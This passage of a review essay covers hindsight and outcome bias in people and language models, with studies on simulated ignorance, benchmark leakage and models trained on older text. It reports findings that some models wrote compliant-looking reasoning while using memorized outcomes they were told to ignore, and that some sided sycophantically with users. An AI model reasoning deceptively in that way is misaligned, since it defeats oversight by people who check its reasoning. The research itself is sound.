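| Order of the two questions | First estimate for the actual outcome | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome missing, then shown | 49.8% | 62.8% |
| Outcome shown, then missing | 58.9% | 49.2% |

The first column reproduces the bias between different people, and the top row within the same people. The bottom row is more surprising because these participants had read the outcome only moments earlier, but once the question no longer mentioned it, they gave about the same estimates as people who had never seen it.

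Salmen and colleagues think that people take the wording of a question as a hint about the answer the experimenter wants. On this view, if the outcome is displayed prominently, people assume it matters, and telling them to ignore it only draws more attention to it. If the outcome is then removed from the question, they infer that they should now disregard it. If so, some of the bias in such experiments comes from how people interpret the task. However, Salmen and colleagues had told all participants beforehand how judgements typically differ with and without hindsight, so some may have given the answer they thought a person without hindsight should give. The same explanation did not prevent the bias when the outcome was shown.

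Two weeks later, 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again, using a question that didn't mention the outcome. They all knew the outcome by then, but their answers depended mainly on which estimate they had given last. If that estimate had been free of the bias, their new answers tended to be too.

Hindsight bias usually persists even when people are warned about it or told to ignore the outcome. Asking them to consider the opposite has worked better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues had neuropsychologists give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct before estimating the probabilities, and this reduced the bias. But Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in 2002 that the bias grew when people had to list ten thoughts about how things could have turned out otherwise. People found the list hard to complete and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives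 were unlikely.

### What a result can legitimately change

Learning a result is often a good reason to change one's mind. Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas had won. The judge would give them a 50% chance in the fifth. If they won it, their record would be three out of five, and the judge could reasonably give them about a 60% chance in a sixth. The judge might also learn something about causes from the victory, for example that the climate harmed the British more than it had seemed to.

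The judge should not say that the Gurkas had looked like 60% favourites before the fifth war, because the evidence available then supported 50%.

Fischhoff originally asked students what the probability of each result "was" in light of the passage. This wording was somewhat ambiguous, because a student might have thought it fair to use the result as a clue to how strong the two armies were. Other students were told to answer as if they did not know the result, which ruled out using it as a clue, but their estimates rose almost as much.

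The derailment shows that the same difference applies to explanations. Investigators who find a fatigue crack in the broken wheel should raise their estimate of how dangerous such cracks are. If the train's operator had no way of knowing about the crack, it would be hindsight bias to conclude that the operator should have expected the accident. Before the derailment, though, someone had skipped a required inspection. It is fair to criticize the operator for that, because the requirement existed before the accident.

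Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that 95% of patients survive and that is clearly the best option. The decision is equally good whether this patient survives or dies. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly when they read that the patient had lived.

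Someone can show outcome bias without hindsight bias, by accepting that the risk was only 5% and still thinking less of the surgeon because the patient died. It is sometimes reasonable to learn about a decision from its outcome. If we don't know what the surgeon knew, a death makes it slightly more likely that the surgeon missed something. That reasoning doesn't apply when we already know everything the surgeon knew.

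*Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* describes how outcome bias affects later decisions. When an animal gets better after treatment, a vet may credit the treatment without giving equal weight to the possibility that the animal would have recovered anyway, and let that belief guide how they treat the next patient. AI agents that learn from their own lucky results could make the same mistake.

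### Telling a model the outcome

Hindsight bias is in one way easier to measure in a language model than in a person. A person cannot unlearn an outcome, so Fischhoff had to compare different groups. A researcher can give the same model the same case in two separate conversations and include the outcome in only one. The memory design, in which people try to recall their earlier predictions, is less useful for models because a model in a new conversation normally has no earlier answer to misremember.

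Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using invented business scenarios. In the hindsight test, the model reads how independent evaluators described a quantity in words, then interprets their estimate as a percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. In one version the model also learns the true value, which the evaluators did not know. A shift in its answer towards the true value counts as hindsight bias.

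Scores could range from −1 to 1, with positive scores indicating the bias. The models averaged 0.33, while choosing answers at random scored 0.01. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.53, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the lowest, 0.17. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest, 0.12, but this tiny model failed to choose any option in a third of all the tests, so its score probably reflects poor reasoning more than resistance to the bias.

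This test resembles the one in which Fischhoff's students guessed other students' answers. Its weakness is that some of the measured shift could be sensible inference. Suppose evaluators describe demand for a new product as "fairly strong", and the model takes this to mean about 70%, then learns that the true figure was 50%. If the evaluators are usually competent, their estimate was probably close to the truth, so the model can reasonably lower its guess about what they meant. The models are also at least two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

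Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models with a design closer to Fischhoff's. Jhang gave each model 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and first asked it to estimate the probability of each consequence. In separate conversations, Jhang told the model that the first consequence had happened, or that the second had, and each time asked it to set that aside and predict from the situation alone.

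In an invented example of the scoring, someone leaves a glass of milk on the kitchen table overnight. A model gives an 80% chance that the milk goes sour and a 10% chance that the cat drinks it. After reading that the milk went sour, the model gives 84% as the chance it would have assigned to that outcome beforehand. After reading instead that the cat drank the milk, it gives 18% for that outcome. The estimates shift by 4 and 8 points towards the outcome the model read about, an average of 6 points. The scoring uses both outcomes because a model that merely favoured the more plausible one would not score highly on both.

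Jhang predicted that estimates would shift towards the disclosed outcome, but they shifted slightly away from it in all four model configurations given this test. The average shift was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was at least 0.3 points at the low reasoning setting and 2.4 at the high one. These figures are conservative statistical bounds, so the actual average shifts were larger.

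The models may have been overcorrecting. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside but still asked for the earlier prediction, estimates for the disclosed outcome rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting. However, the situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. Jhang does not claim to know what caused the negative shifts.

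Jhang also asked models for five weighted estimates instead of a single number. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting, this moved the reconstructed estimates 4.5 points towards the disclosed outcome. As with the people who had to list ten alternatives, asking for more did not reliably reduce the outcome's influence.

There is still little research of this kind. Jhang cites only two earlier studies of hindsight bias in language models, the work by Malberg and colleagues and *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026), by Misaki Matsuura and colleagues. The latter examines how models' judgements change when they see data from later in a patient's history, and Jhang describes its results as shifts consistent with hindsight bias in comparisons of clinical timelines. Experiments that test the effect of reporting each of several rival outcomes, as Fischhoff's and Jhang's did, seem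 to be rarer still. Together, the results do not support a general claim that models have hindsight bias as people do. Older models' judgements moved towards a value they had read, while some newer models' judgements moved slightly away from an outcome they had been told to ignore.

### When the evidence already reflects the outcome

A model can benefit from hindsight even if nobody tells it the outcome, because the person who wrote down the evidence may have known it. Fischhoff's students thought different facts were relevant depending on the result they had read. Similarly, when a doctor writes up a case after making the diagnosis, the diagnosis may affect which facts the doctor mentions.

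Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much hindsight might matter in tests of medical AI. Developers often build these tests from hospital records, using summaries that doctors wrote when patients left. Zhu and colleagues gave four fairly small language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. One description contained only the kind of information available on arrival, such as the patient's main complaint, vital signs and medical history. Another was a summary that an AI model had written from the later records, in the style of an existing benchmark.

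| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information from arrival | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge record | 45.3% |

The benchmark-style summaries had already been filtered to remove any that stated the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues also deleted diagnosis terms from all the descriptions, accuracy fell by a few points everywhere, but the gaps stayed the same. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools), which suggests bleeding in the gut. Rewriting the arrival information as a story, in the style of the summaries, improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the difference.

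Some of the advantage may be legitimate, because doctors question patients when they arrive and the database contains no notes from those conversations. A patient may well have mentioned black stools at the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap of about 14 points between the arrival information and the summaries as the maximum effect of hindsight.

Many of these tests also use a second AI model to make up results for medical examinations that were never carried out on the real patient. Benchmark developers have worried that a model given the diagnosis might reveal it in these results. Zhu and colleagues found that giving the model the diagnosis barely changed how strongly the invented laboratory results pointed to it. The write-up of the case was a much bigger concern.

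*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to detect more direct use of later evidence. Each piece of evidence has a random four-character code. If a model justifies a decision by citing the code of evidence that was not yet available when the decision was made, it has used hindsight. Counting these citations gives a minimum for how often models use hindsight, since a model can also use later evidence without citing it.

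An explanation of a past event can give away the outcome through its choice of facts, even when the outcome itself is hidden. For example, an article written after a share price fell may emphasize the missed forecast and leave out the strong sales. A model asked to predict the price from that article could get the direction right without knowing how to choose between those facts beforehand.

### Choosing evidence before and after seeing it

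*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) studies how a model chooses what information to ask for when diagnosing a patient. The model starts with a brief description of the patient and asks for one piece of information at a time. In what Ling calls the hindsight condition, the model is given all the facts of the completed case except the diagnosis, and ranks those most useful for reaching it. A fresh call to the model then makes a diagnosis from the chosen facts.

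The model correctly diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases after three requests made before seeing the complete case, and 73.5% when given three facts chosen from the complete case. The paper lists the main model as GPT-5.5 in its main text but as DeepSeek V3.2 in its appendix. Ling also compared four models on 59 cases, and all of them did better with facts chosen from the complete case.

This experiment measures how much easier it is to recognize useful evidence than to ask for it. Despite its name, it does not measure hindsight bias, because nobody told the model the diagnosis or asked it how predictable anything had been.

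Part of the gap arose because only 58.7% of the model's requests produced a new fact. The rest were for facts it already had or that were not in the record, so three requests produced an average of 2.09 facts. When Ling cut the list chosen afterwards in each case to the same number of facts, accuracy was still 63.0%.

Ling also gave the model a menu of things it could ask about, with the results hidden. Among the 120 cases in this test, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, compared with 75.0% with facts chosen afterwards. So wording the requests was not the main difficulty.

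In 64.6% of the 181 cases, the model made six requests without getting the fact it would have ranked first after seeing everything. Ling found that adding that fact to cases the model had got wrong corrected the diagnosis more often than adding another fact from the same patient. The difference was 38.8 percentage points in the 33 cases that allowed a full comparison.

Even an excellent doctor would do worse when choosing tests before seeing the results. Suppose a patient could have any of ten tests, and only one would come back abnormal. Someone who has seen all ten results can pick that one, but a doctor ordering tests has to guess which it will be. Ling accepts that this makes some of the gap unavoidable. The model had also already diagnosed all 181 cases correctly from the full record, so the figures don't measure how it does on cases it could not solve.

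Some of the gap seems avoidable, though. In a separate set of 200 cases, a better questioning method raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 percentage points over the usual one. A model that can identify the decisive fact in a finished case may have the medical knowledge it needs but still choose its questions poorly.

### Asking a model to answer as if it did not know

Jhang's results raise the more general question of what happens when a model is asked to disregard information in its prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026) studied this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using facts about people instead of outcomes. They adapted an existing dataset into 65 scenarios about whether to give someone a loan, a promotion or something similar. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's gender and race, and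 one "blinded" version that mentioned neither.

The blinded version shows directly what the model answers without the information. For each answer, Christian and Mazor calculated the logarithm of the odds, in logits, that the model would say "yes" instead of "no". They then measured how far the answers to the full versions were from the answer to the blinded version.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from blinded answer (logits) | GPT-4.1: average distance (logits) |
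|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a rewritten version without race and gender, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction made the answers less like the blinded ones, and asking the model what it would have said if it didn't know moved them furthest away. If a model's blinded answer gives "yes" a 50% chance, an upward shift of 1.34 logits would raise that to 79%, and a shift of 5.46 logits would raise it to 99.6%. But when the blinded answer is already a near-certain "yes", even a large upward shift does not change the decision.

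The instructions partly reduced the models' average preferences for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from what the model would have said without the information. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men slightly. When instructed to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a larger margin. Checking only the averages across all scenarios could miss such reversals.

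In the experiment by Salmen and colleagues, participants gave something like a foresight answer once the question no longer contained the outcome. The models in the last row of the table had a rewritten scenario without race or gender and an instruction to think only about that text. However, the original was still earlier in the conversation, and their answers remained far from the blinded ones. The tasks differ too much to compare people and models directly, but it seems unwise to assume that a remedy for one will work for the other.

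Christian and Mazor's solution was to give the model a tool for sending questions to a copy of itself that had not seen the conversation. The model could leave out whatever it was supposed to ignore and read the copy's answer, whereas a person would have to imagine what they would have said without that information.

The models did not use this tool reliably on their own. When told to answer as if they did not know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself 35% of the time and Qwen only 8%. Their questions sometimes revealed the person's gender through words such as "he" or "she". When Christian and Mazor supplied answers from properly blinded copies, the models mostly followed them and came much closer to their blinded decisions.

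Christian and Mazor found similar results for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated view. Seeing a blinded copy's answer greatly reduced this tendency. In a minority of cases, the model rejected the copy's answer and sided with the user. Christian and Mazor regard these cases as knowing bias, since the model had seen the unbiased answer.

The same method should work for outcomes in a prompt. Someone who wants to know whether a model would have predicted a fall in a company's shares can start a new conversation, supply the earnings report without the price move, and ask for a probability. The report must have been written before the fall, as Zhu and colleagues' medical summaries show. If the fall is in the model's training data, the answer may still reflect it.

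## Whether a model can reason as if it did not know what happened

Starting a new conversation keeps an outcome out of a model's prompt, but not out of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model has true ignorance of an event that came after its training cutoff. If the event came earlier and someone instructs the model to answer as if it did not know the result, the ignorance is only simulated. If simulated ignorance worked, researchers could score a model on decades of past elections and earnings reports in an afternoon, instead of waiting months for new ones.

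### Why a forecast of the past is hard to interpret

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of each figure and the date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. For earlier periods, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 for quarterly economic growth. For later periods, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95. GPT-4o had evidently memorized the earlier figures.

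When told to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of the quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, although the data included only about five such quarters.

The researcher wants the answer a model would have given if its developers had trained it only on text from before the event, but the available model was also trained on later text. Suppose this model is told to use nothing from after 2007 and correctly forecasts the 2008 financial crisis. It may have followed the instruction and reasoned well, or it may have drawn on descriptions of the crisis in its training data. If it fails to forecast the crisis, it may have made a forecast based only on the earlier information, or it may have imitated what economists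 believed in 2007, which its training data also describe. Since either outcome has both kinds of explanation, researchers cannot tell from the answers alone how well the model would have forecast, and economists call such a quantity non-identified.

Jhang's results give the worry about bad forecasts some empirical support, since newer models shifted slightly away from an outcome they had been told to ignore. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend the argument to models given further training to make them forget, because a model that has learned to withhold a fact can give the same answers as one that has lost it. Failing to find a memory is also weak evidence that it is gone, since a differently worded question might bring it out.

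The problem also affects tasks that do not look like forecasting. If someone asks whether a 2007 article about house prices is optimistic, a model whose training data cover the crash may answer differently from one whose data stop in 2007. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describe an experiment in which a model reading company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. Knowing the result can change which facts seem important, as it did for Fischhoff's students.

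### Nine models told to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated ignorance can stand in for true ignorance. The test used about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among nine models, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff.

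Each model answered the questions under four conditions: with or without a chain of thought, and with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. All the questions resolved after that date. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, a model that followed the instruction should have scored about the same on both.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contain so much about events such as elections.

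Asking for a chain of thought made little further difference when models had the instruction. Without the instruction, it lowered their scores on questions whose answers they could have seen and raised their scores on the others. Li and colleagues suggest that a model answering directly often retrieves the result, and that writing out reasons first disrupts that retrieval.

They also had GPT-4o check the chains of thought for information from after the date in the instruction. It found none in more than 98% of the chains written under the instruction, and human checkers agreed with 94% of its verdicts on a sample of 36. Nearly all the reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, but the scores were still better than they should have been.

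Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024, a Gemini model reasoned that lasting ceasefires within a year are relatively rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, and Li and colleagues suspect that such reasoning rationalizes a result the model already knew. But a well-informed person could have written the same thing in January 2023. In another case, a Gemini model clearly used knowledge it was supposed to ignore. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, it cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications and answered 100%.

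Three of the nine models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had received extra training in reasoning before they answer. They forecast the later questions well, but the instruction left them with larger gaps:

| Gap in Brier score under the instruction | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-trained models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues think that this training, by rewarding both correct answers and compliant reasoning, teaches models to construct respectable arguments for answers they have memorized. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not vary the training, and the three models may simply have memorized more. Li and colleagues also emphasize that these models had cleaner chains of thought, but GPT-4o passed 98.8% of their chains, compared with 98.2% of the other models' chains. That difference is too small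 to give the explanation much support. The finding that a clean chain of thought can accompany a leaked answer does not depend on this difference.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only predictions from the first two weeks of each question, which suggests the later questions were not much harder. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. That gap of 0.13 is larger than any in the table, so these averages were probably measured without the instruction.

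Another check used questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data stopped in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's continued until about the end of the year. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not a better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its training cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

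The sorting by date was imperfect. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. They also use a question about an Israel–Lebanon ceasefire by 1 January 2025 as an example of true ignorance in a Gemini Pro model, although they put that model's cutoff in January 2025.

### Memorized outcomes and recent news

DeepSeek-V3.2's training data also included news from the last two or three months of 2024, which GPT-5.1's did not. That news would have helped it judge a question that resolved in December, even if it had no memory of the outcome. This difference matters when measuring how much memorized outcomes inflate a score, but it hardly matters for Li and colleagues' main purpose, because the instruction ruled out all knowledge from after January 2023.

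In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorized the answers, yet four of the five did better on the older questions than on the newer ones. The largest difference was 0.061 Brier points, with scores measured relative to the crowd's forecasts. Models know most about the world near their cutoff, and that knowledge gradually goes out of date. A researcher who took better scores on older questions as a sign of memorization would have wrongly concluded that all four models had memorized answers.

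Zhang and Stadie also prove that past forecasts and outcomes alone, however many there are, cannot separate skill, recent knowledge and memorized outcomes. But they show that other information can help, such as the training cutoff. Useful background knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in errors there suggests memorization. By this standard, the abrupt changes at each model's own cutoff are better evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion than the comparison of 0.136 with 0.204.

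The other source is a control model that could not have been trained on any of the answers. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.08 worse on questions after a certain date, and a similar control's score is 0.05 worse. If background knowledge fades equally fast in both, the remaining 0.03 is the estimated benefit of memorized outcomes. Adding that to a score of 0.14 on the older questions gives an adjusted score of 0.17. A poorly matched control can make the adjustment wrong. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimated benefit rose to 0.055 for a model that had shown no significant benefit with a better-matched control.

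Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that without any memory, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09. Halving the error removes three-quarters of the penalty because the Brier score squares the error. Memory helps most with surprising outcomes, since the model would have forecast them poorly without it.

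Zhang and Stadie tested their method by training two copies of a model on 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The text included news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions, which stated the outcomes for only one of the copies. Training on one article with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. The method found a jump at the right date in the copy trained on the outcomes and no significant jump in the other.

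They then compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts by earlier models in its family and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. With other companies' models as controls, they found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or for three other leading models at their own cutoffs. Those tests could have missed jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

### Changing the date and measuring familiarity

Another way to test whether a model is relying on memory is to keep the evidence the same and change the date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models pairs of prompts with identical figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation. One prompt might be dated May 2005 and the other February 2030. Both instructed the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 and to forecast one year ahead. A model that obeyed would have little reason to give different forecasts for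 the two dates. They collected 100 forecasts per prompt for 80 real dates between 2005 and 2025, and none of the models passed.

For the 2005 prompt, the model Kimi K2 forecast that the Federal Reserve's interest rate would be 5.0% in May 2006. It cited the central bank's behavior in the 1990s as its reason and described the explanation as "based only on information available through 15 May 2002". The actual rate on the forecast date was 5%. A careful economist might have reached the same figure in the same way, so this answer alone does not prove that the model used its knowledge of the outcome. Comparing it with the answers to the 2030 prompts does give grounds for suspicion.

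Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model could fail for other reasons, such as associating certain years with science fiction. It could also pass while using forbidden knowledge in both forecasts. In a second version of the test, they moved the date in the instruction forward to the true date of the figures. All three models failed this version too, which could mean either that they used later knowledge or that they benefited from knowing the background to that period.

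*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) also removed the date from some prompts and put a wrong one in others. Jia gave 15 models monthly US economic data and asked for trading ideas, each with a predicted market direction. Jia then measured how much more pessimistic a model's ideas were for crisis months, such as those in late 2008, than for calm years. If stating the date widens that difference, the model is using something not in the data.

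All six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 showed this effect, but none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure did so. When the stated date was wrong, the pessimism tended to follow the stated date. Claude Haiku 4.5's ideas were 49.5 percentage points more responsive to the stated date than to the true one.

A model can remember outcomes without using them. Llama 3.1 70B could recall market movements up to its training cutoff, but telling it the date did not make its ideas significantly more pessimistic in crisis months. Tests that measure only recall may therefore overstate how much a model's memory affects its forecasts.

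Jia also measured when each model's recall of monthly market movements ended. For five of the seven models with both a measurable and an official cutoff, recall ended three to eight months before the official date. GPT-5.5's recall ended in June 2025, six months before the cutoff at which Zhang and Stadie found a jump. The tasks differ, and a model may have read enough to answer a widely discussed question without having learned how the market moved that month.

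HindsightBench results can depend on technical details such as numerical precision. Running Qwen3.6-27B at a different precision reduced the effect of the date from 19.3 points to 5.6.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) uses a score called Lookahead Propensity to measure how familiar a text is to a model. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the least likely 20% of the text's tokens. Common words are easy to predict in any text, but a model that also predicts the unusual ones well has probably seen the text before. If the two least likely tokens in a ten-token headline have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the headline's score is 0.002.

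They then check whether a model forecasts better from more familiar headlines. When Meta's Llama 3.3 rated a company's news one standard deviation more favourably, the company's shares returned an average of 0.197 percentage points more the next day. That figure grew by 0.077 points with each standard deviation increase in familiarity. In a separate test of Llama 2 on headlines published after its release, familiarity no longer made a significant difference.

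The test assumes that a model familiar with a headline has probably also read about what happened next. Gao and colleagues give the example of a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak, followed a day later by an article reporting that the shares had closed 318% higher. The assumption is plausible because the two kinds of article usually appear close together. But the test measures familiarity imperfectly. In earlier work by others, the same statistic ranked a text that a model had seen above an unseen one only 72% of the time.

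### Removing names and dates

Removing the date and other identifying details from a text may not stop a model from using its memory, because the model can often work out what the text is about. Dehkordi and colleagues' models could often identify companies from anonymized news, and longer documents contain more clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening statement of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, with names, numbers, places and dates replaced by placeholders, and the model named the company, quarter and year. It also identified the company in every anonymized call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's.

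Economic data can reveal the date as well. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the model gpt-6-luna to simulate how households respond to economic news, and used the simulation to predict a monthly index of US consumer confidence. They left out dates and past values of the index. But when they showed the model the same undated material for each of 147 months and asked it to identify the month, its answer was exactly right in 81% of queries and within one month for 99% of the months.

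The undated material included prices, government policies and newspaper headlines, which together describe a month in great detail. After Jia removed more of the context, Qwen3.6-27B could correctly date only 9% of the months. Removing enough detail to hide the date may also remove evidence a good forecaster would need.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether the simulation's forecasts relied on memory. They expected forecasts based on memory to err in the same direction as the model's recollection of the index, but found no significant sign of this. They also compared the simulation with repeating the previous month's figure. In months when the model could not recall the index to within one point, the simulation's typical error was 3.85 points, compared with 4.73 for repeating the old figure. In months when the model could, the errors were almost equal, at 3.48 and 3.44.

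The model was therefore probably not copying remembered values of the index. It may still have benefited from a more general memory of the period, such as how people reacted to the pandemic, which these tests might not detect.

### Models trained only on older text

A more reliable solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Teaching such a model to follow instructions can bring back later knowledge, because the usual examples are written by present-day people or models. To avoid this, the team made examples from each year's documents, using only words that appeared in the source document or on a list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

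The twelve models are built the same way, so comparing them gives an estimate of how much knowledge of the future helps. Yan and colleagues had them judge whether 61,290 headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, then calculated the returns from buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 3.20 when each headline went to the model trained only up to the previous year. It rose to 3.65 when the 2024 model judged all the headlines, so most of the apparent skill on this task did not depend on knowledge of the future.

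He, Lv and colleagues (2025) developed a similar series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, and treat its accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how much is really predictable. Ren and colleagues report that its trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, so at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The rest might come from memory, or from the unrestricted models being more capable.

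Lower ability is the main cost of a strict cutoff. On a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would score about 25%, the models with early or strict cutoffs did much worse than Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small model from 2025:

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters (weights) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
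| DatedGPT, earliest version | 2013 | 1.3 billion | 45.9% |
| DatedGPT, latest version | 2024 | 1.3 billion | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists other projects with historical cutoffs, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers can ask these models about a century of later events whose outcomes are on record but absent from the models' training data.

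Old text is scarce, though, and digital archives contain many later additions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of English text after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. They report that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 correctly named the person who was US president in 1936.

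Luo and colleagues tested their model, TypewriterLM, by measuring the probability it assigned to descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after its cutoff than to earlier ones, whereas a modern Llama model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the cutoff had an effect, but it does not rule out isolated leaks.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026) tests how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to suitable answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write answers. This limits their use in studying explanations, since a model may recognize a fitting explanation without being able to write one.

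### The 1911 test

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

A model could guess the direction of a share price by luck, but probably not a complete theory of gravity. The model could check its theory against the known shift in Mercury's orbit. Researchers could then test the theory on later observations, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured during the 1919 eclipse.

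A single modern footnote about curved spacetime, or a researcher's hint in the prompt, could spoil the experiment. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model trained on a collection like TypewriterLM's might fail from having seen too little physics. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text. Its digitized books include some science, but all of the text is in English, and Einstein published mainly in German.

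One way to check would be to train a second model in the same way on text up to 1920, when accounts of general relativity were in print. If that model could not even explain the theory, the 1911 model's failure to discover it would be very weak evidence about its ability to make discoveries.

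## What forecasts of later events can and cannot show

Even a model trained on recent text has true ignorance of anything that has not happened yet. A prospective test makes use of this in four steps:

1. Someone writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. For example, will a company's shares close lower on the day after its next earnings report than on the day before?
2. Forecasters record their probabilities, and their reasons if the organizers want them, while nobody knows the answer.
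3. The deadline passes and the organizers apply the rule.
4. They score the recorded probabilities, usually with the Brier score.

Unlike Bloomberg in 2003, a forecaster who has recorded a reason cannot replace it once the result is known.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of test the gold standard. But it can take months or years, so researchers often run backtests instead. They pick a past date, limit the forecaster to information from before it, and ask about events that have happened since. Backtests risk outcome leakage, in which knowledge of the result can reach the forecaster through its training data, its search results or the questions themselves.

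### How questions and searches give away answers

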